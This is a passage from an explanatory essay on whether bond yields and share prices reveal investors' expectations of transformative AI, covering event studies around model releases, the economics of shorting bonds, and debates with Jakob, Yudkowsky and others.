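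Christensen and Rudebusch also found falls, even in windows of only three days. The ten-year inflation-linked yield fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day in those windows, which adds up to almost one percentage point over 75 days.

These findings are evidence that bond investors react to AI. But they seem to buy more bonds when transformative AI looks closer, while the essay's argument implies they would buy fewer.

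Using a simple model in which everyone shares the same prospects, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year (1.47 points over all 30 releases) or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points (2.93 points in total). The second explanation is hard to believe because it requires investors before ChatGPT to have seen at least a 2.93% chance of such an outcome every year, or about 59% over 30 years. Real yields at the end of 2022 were far too low for that.

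Bond prices give another reason to doubt it. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the risk of extinction alone should not affect their relative prices. Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

The authors consider their model too simple to settle the matter. The mechanisms described earlier, such as high saving by the rich, could lower yields even if expected growth rose. But it is odd that neither Nvidia's share price nor the wider stock market reacted comparably, since Nvidia sells chips to several of the companies in the study.

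The result also depends heavily on which models are studied. Andrews and Farboodi's sample consists almost entirely of closed models, which their developers control. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds was 13 to 18 basis points lower than the general trend would imply. After an open-weight release, it was 11 to 15 basis points higher. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

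The difference was smaller for inflation-linked bonds (15 to 18 basis points) than for ordinary ones (27 to 30), so changes in expected inflation probably account for part of it. The rise after open-weight releases was also less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some tests it was indistinguishable from the general trend. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results change little when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open-weight models, but Björkegren's sample includes several others.

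Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away. This casts doubt on the idea that yields respond mainly to the speed of AI progress. Investors may care more about who will profit from a model, or expect open-weight models to encourage more companies to borrow and invest. The release dates may also have coincided with other movements in the bond market, in which case the falls in yields around closed-model releases may not be a response to AI.

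## Would investors who expect transformative AI move bond prices?

Low bond yields show what well-informed investors expect only if those investors would trade on their beliefs with enough money to change the price. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish thought they would, but many of the essay's early readers disagreed.

### The case for efficient bond prices

Chow and colleagues argue that if real rates ought to be three percentage points higher, whoever notices first can make a fortune. They doubt that professional investors would leave hundreds of billions of dollars unclaimed. Even if most investors don't understand AI, a minority may be able to move prices, because the best-informed have the most to gain from trading.

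The essay gives two examples of investors working out something that was not public. In 1954, after the announcement of American hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND research institute, correctly concluded from these price moves that the bombs contained lithium, and RAND's leaders suppressed his paper. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information came out.

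In both cases the event had already happened, and some people probably knew or suspected the answer, whereas nobody has inside knowledge of the date of transformative AI.

Readers also argued about whether investors were slow to react to COVID. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, two weeks after one commenter's household discussed stocking up for a lockdown. Another commenter replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading. Either way, the delay lasted weeks, whereas investors would have to be wrong about AI for years. But daily case counts soon resolved the uncertainty about COVID, and there is no comparable measure for AI.

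### Betting on higher rates

Anyone who thinks bond investors are wrong can sell long-term government bonds short, which means borrowing the bonds, selling them and buying them back later. The trade makes money if yields rise. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point.

Chow and colleagues suggest shorting LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked Treasury bonds and has a duration of 20. Multiplying the duration by the rise in rates gives an estimate of the fund's percentage loss, which is about 60% for a rise of three percentage points. This method overstates the loss when rates rise a lot. For a single payment due in 20 years, a rise in the yield from 1.6% to 4.6% cuts the price by about 44%.

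Chow and his coauthors use the same rule to estimate how much money is at stake. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury debt with an average duration of four, so a three-percentage-point rise in yields would cost them 17 × 4 × 3% = $2.04 trillion. Bonds maturing in more than ten years account for 55% of that loss. If only their yields rose, investors would lose about $1.1 trillion, which Chow and his coauthors round down to $1 trillion.

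An investor who is right about AI can still do badly by shorting bonds. Yields may fall first and force the investor to close the position, as Chow and his coauthors acknowledge. The return also depends on how soon yields rise. A two-percentage-point rise in yields earns about 40% on bonds with a duration of 20, which is 8% a year if the rise takes five years but only 2% a year if it takes twenty.

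Costs reduce the return further. A commenter on the essay by Chow and colleagues reported that borrowing LTPZ cost 7% a year. Funds that short-sell for their customers charged about 1%, and their hidden costs added an estimated 1% to 4% a year.

Chow and his coauthors also mention a fund that bets against ordinary Treasury bonds with triple leverage. They calculate that, with a duration of 18, it would return 18 × 3 × 3 = 162% if rates rose by three percentage points. Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that such funds reset their leverage every day, so the result depends on the path of prices. If bond prices fall by 10% one day and return to their starting point the next, a triple-short fund gains 30% and then loses a third, which leaves it down 13%. Between January 2019 and January 2023, the fund they mention lost about 20% even though 20-year yields rose by about one percentage point.

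Real yields have risen since the essay came out, but shorting LTPZ has probably earned little. The 30-year real yield had risen about 1.4 percentage points by August 2026, which by our rough calculation lowered the price of bonds with a duration of 20 by about a quarter. A borrowing fee of 7% a year would have used up nearly all of a short seller's gain, assuming the fee stayed the same and interest on the sale proceeds covered the interest and inflation adjustments owed to the lender. Someone with a cheaper way to make the bet would have kept more, but most of the rise in yields probably had little to do with expectations of transformative AI.

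### Borrowing and spending now

Chow and his coauthors also suggest borrowing at today's rates and spending the money while it is still useful, for instance on AI safety research. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%.

A borrower benefits from spending the money early, even if other investors never notice that rates were too low. A short seller profits only if those investors change their minds and bond prices fall.

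Philip Trammell's argument for patient philanthropy is that a donor who cares equally about all future years should often save, because investments grow. Chow and his coauthors argue for "impatient philanthropy", in which a donor who expects transformative AI soon should discount the future at a rate above the interest rate, and so should give sooner.

Investors who want to borrow because they expect transformative AI would struggle to find a lender. Few banks would make an unsecured loan with most of the repayment due in 15 years or more, because many borrowers would default. Short-selling isn't a substitute, because brokers demand collateral. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who commented on the essay, would not advise such borrowing unless long-term loans were available, AI timelines were obviously shorter and there was something useful to do with the money. For most people who expect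 transformative AI, it is more practical to save less or spend existing savings. A charitable foundation with a large endowment could do that easily.

### Profits that come too late

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (Jakob, 2023) accepts the essay's two scenarios, extinction and explosive growth. Jakob argues that investors who expected either would still not bet on it, because they could not collect their winnings if humanity went extinct and would hardly need the money after explosive growth.

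He imagines a machine that will pay its owner $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. Money no longer matters by then, so the $100 is worthless to the last owner, and nobody should pay to become the last owner. The owner before that therefore can't sell the machine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, so it is worth nothing today, even if everyone knows it will pay. If the $100 came while money still mattered, patient investors would compete to buy the machine now.

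On this view, believers can only spend more. Jakob puts the world's total assets at $500 trillion or more and estimates that something like tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save before interest rates moved. Rates would then reflect the expectations of upper-middle-class savers in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument about extinction. Traders bet on an event in advance because they expect to profit once everybody agrees that it has happened. They could do this even with an approaching asteroid, since astronomers could convince everyone before it hit. But he thinks people would still be arguing about AI in the week before it killed them. Traders who saw the danger would have no reason to bet on it, and the most perceptive would go on holiday with their families instead, because being right would bring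 no reward and being wrong could get them fired.

Chow and colleagues reply that this objection would rule out every bet against a wrong price, since all such bets depend on other people later changing their minds. A short seller needs investors to become worried or excited before transformative AI arrives, while there is still time to enjoy the profit. Joel Becker, commenting on Jakob's response, thinks this is likely because someone who expects transformative AI should also expect others to anticipate it.

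Caleb Maresca, whose models appeared earlier, adds that profits might matter even afterwards. People with a trillion dollars may still envy those with a quadrillion, or want things that only the richest can own. Jakob answers that if money keeps its value, the prospect of AI shouldn't make people save less, so the essay's argument fails. This goes too far, because people can have good reason to save less even if money keeps some of its value. With σ at 1, ten years of 30% growth make an extra dollar about a fourteenth as useful as it is today, but a large enough profit would still be worth having.

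The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much warning investors will get. Chow and his co-authors concede that their bet fails if AI takes over almost overnight and investors notice nothing beforehand, but they think this requires a narrow combination of beliefs. One critic thought the bet would also fail in a less extreme case, where AI is ten years away but most people realise it only one to three years before it arrives. An early bet would then tie up money for seven years or more, at a heavy cost, in return for a short period of wealth. Another commenter expected faster growth and AI-related wars or terrorism to come first, which would give investors a warning and time to profit.

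Even if Jakob's argument is right, low rates are still evidence about what ordinary savers expect. If savers in general expected extinction or abundance, they would save less, and rates would rise without anyone placing a bet. But low rates are weaker evidence about what a well-informed minority expects, and bond prices would be useful as a forecast if they reflected that minority's expectations.

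### Too few believers

The minority may also be too small to move bond prices. In a comment on Jakob's response, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, wrote that investors can profit from short timelines. He said the believers he knew were doing so by buying shares in AI companies, where they expected better returns than from betting on interest rates. But in April 2023 there were too few believers even to set the price of semiconductor shares, and the bond market is far larger.

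Prices can change with hardly any trading when everyone learns the same news. But if investors disagree, sceptics buy the bonds that believers sell, and the price may barely move until the believers have grown rich or persuaded others. Yudkowsky points to the 2008 financial crisis, in which some traders made fortunes from bets that had not moved the wider market beforehand.

Professional incentives may make this worse. A commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said that nobody in that market was discussing a surge in growth from AI, and that traders rarely price in events more than a year or two ahead. Pension funds and banks often have to hold government bonds whatever they expect. A reader of an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish added that clients reward traders for picking good investments, not for working out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10% so that clients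 can decide whether to stop saving.

The hedge-fund trader also expected the Federal Reserve to resist. If speculators drove up long-term rates years before any boom, borrowing would fall and the economy would suffer, so the Fed would cut its own rate and buy bonds. Speculators acting alone do face this danger, but the Fed would find it harder to hold rates down if households had begun to save less, because their extra spending would push up inflation.

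In a comment summarising their replies, Chow and colleagues argue that wealthy investors were already taking advanced AI seriously. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the idea that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. They also stress that government bond markets are among the largest and most liquid in the world, which should make mispricing harder to sustain.

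By late 2026, it is no longer plausible that investors ignore AI. The developer Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Bond yields have also shifted around the release dates of new models. But a company can be worth that much without anyone expecting explosive economic growth. At 25 times yearly profit, a $1.75 trillion company needs to earn $70 billion a year, less than a thousandth of the world's output.

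Investors who expect 30% growth or extinction may still be rare. If so, yields would correctly reflect that most investors expect neither, but someone who already knew this would learn little from yields. In 2023, a commenter made this point about short timelines. Chow and his co-authors rejected it because they see a market price as the judgement of the people with the best information and the most to gain, rather than a count of opinions. Their reply holds only if those people can profit before it is too late and have enough money to outweigh the sceptics.

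### Spending under the threat of extinction

The essay also assumes that people who fear extinction will want to spend more now. One reader doubted this, comparing them to a card player who can win only by drawing a particular card and so should play as if it will come. People might similarly plan only for the futures in which humanity survives, since their savings make no difference in the others. They would then save as much as before.

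This reasoning leaves out the enjoyment that money can buy before the disaster. Money may not buy much enjoyment with one day left, but it could pay for early retirement or time with children if there are ten years left. The evidence described earlier also suggests that people who expect to die sooner save less.

A more serious problem is that people may gain little by changing their plans. Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over 40 years and learns that there is a 50% chance that everyone will die after five. With σ at 1, no impatience and an interest rate of zero, the best plan is to raise spending from $50,000 to about $89,000 a year for five years, then cut it to about $44,000 if humanity survives. By our calculation, the new plan is only as good as spending 4% more every year under the old one. Many people might not bother, especially if they were unsure of the odds or worried about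 being poor later. Interest rates could then rise much less than the essay's model implies, even if most people believed in the danger.

### Why high share prices do not settle the question

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in their appendix that share prices are not a better guide than bonds to believers' expectations, even if believers mostly buy shares. As noted earlier, share prices can't measure the fear of extinction. The companies that build aligned AI also might not keep the profits, because of voluntary limits or because governments take them over. The successful developer might also be a private company with no public share price, as OpenAI was in 2023. That concern is weaker now that investors can buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market.

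The effect of interest rates on share prices is harder to avoid. In a standard formula, the value of the whole stock market is

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's dividends, r is the interest rate and g is the growth of dividends. Suppose dividends grow as fast as the economy. The Ramsey rule then turns the bottom of the fraction into ρ + (σ − 1)g. If σ is 1, growth cancels out and has no effect on share prices. With ρ at 1% and σ at 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 4% lowers share prices by 40%. With σ at 0.9, it raises them by a third. Chow and colleagues note that economists disagree about which case is realistic.

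Some readers suggested comparing AI companies with the rest of the stock market, since a rise in interest rates would affect both. One of them preferred semiconductor shares and noted that Nvidia had risen by about 161% in less than a year, almost exactly what Chow and his coauthors hoped to earn from the triple-leveraged bet against bonds. The comparison helps, although higher rates hurt companies more when their profits lie further in the future. It also shows only how much profit investors expect from AI companies. A high price for Anthropic could come from investors who expect a very profitable industry in an otherwise ordinary economy, or from investors who fear extinction but want to own the winners if humanity survives.
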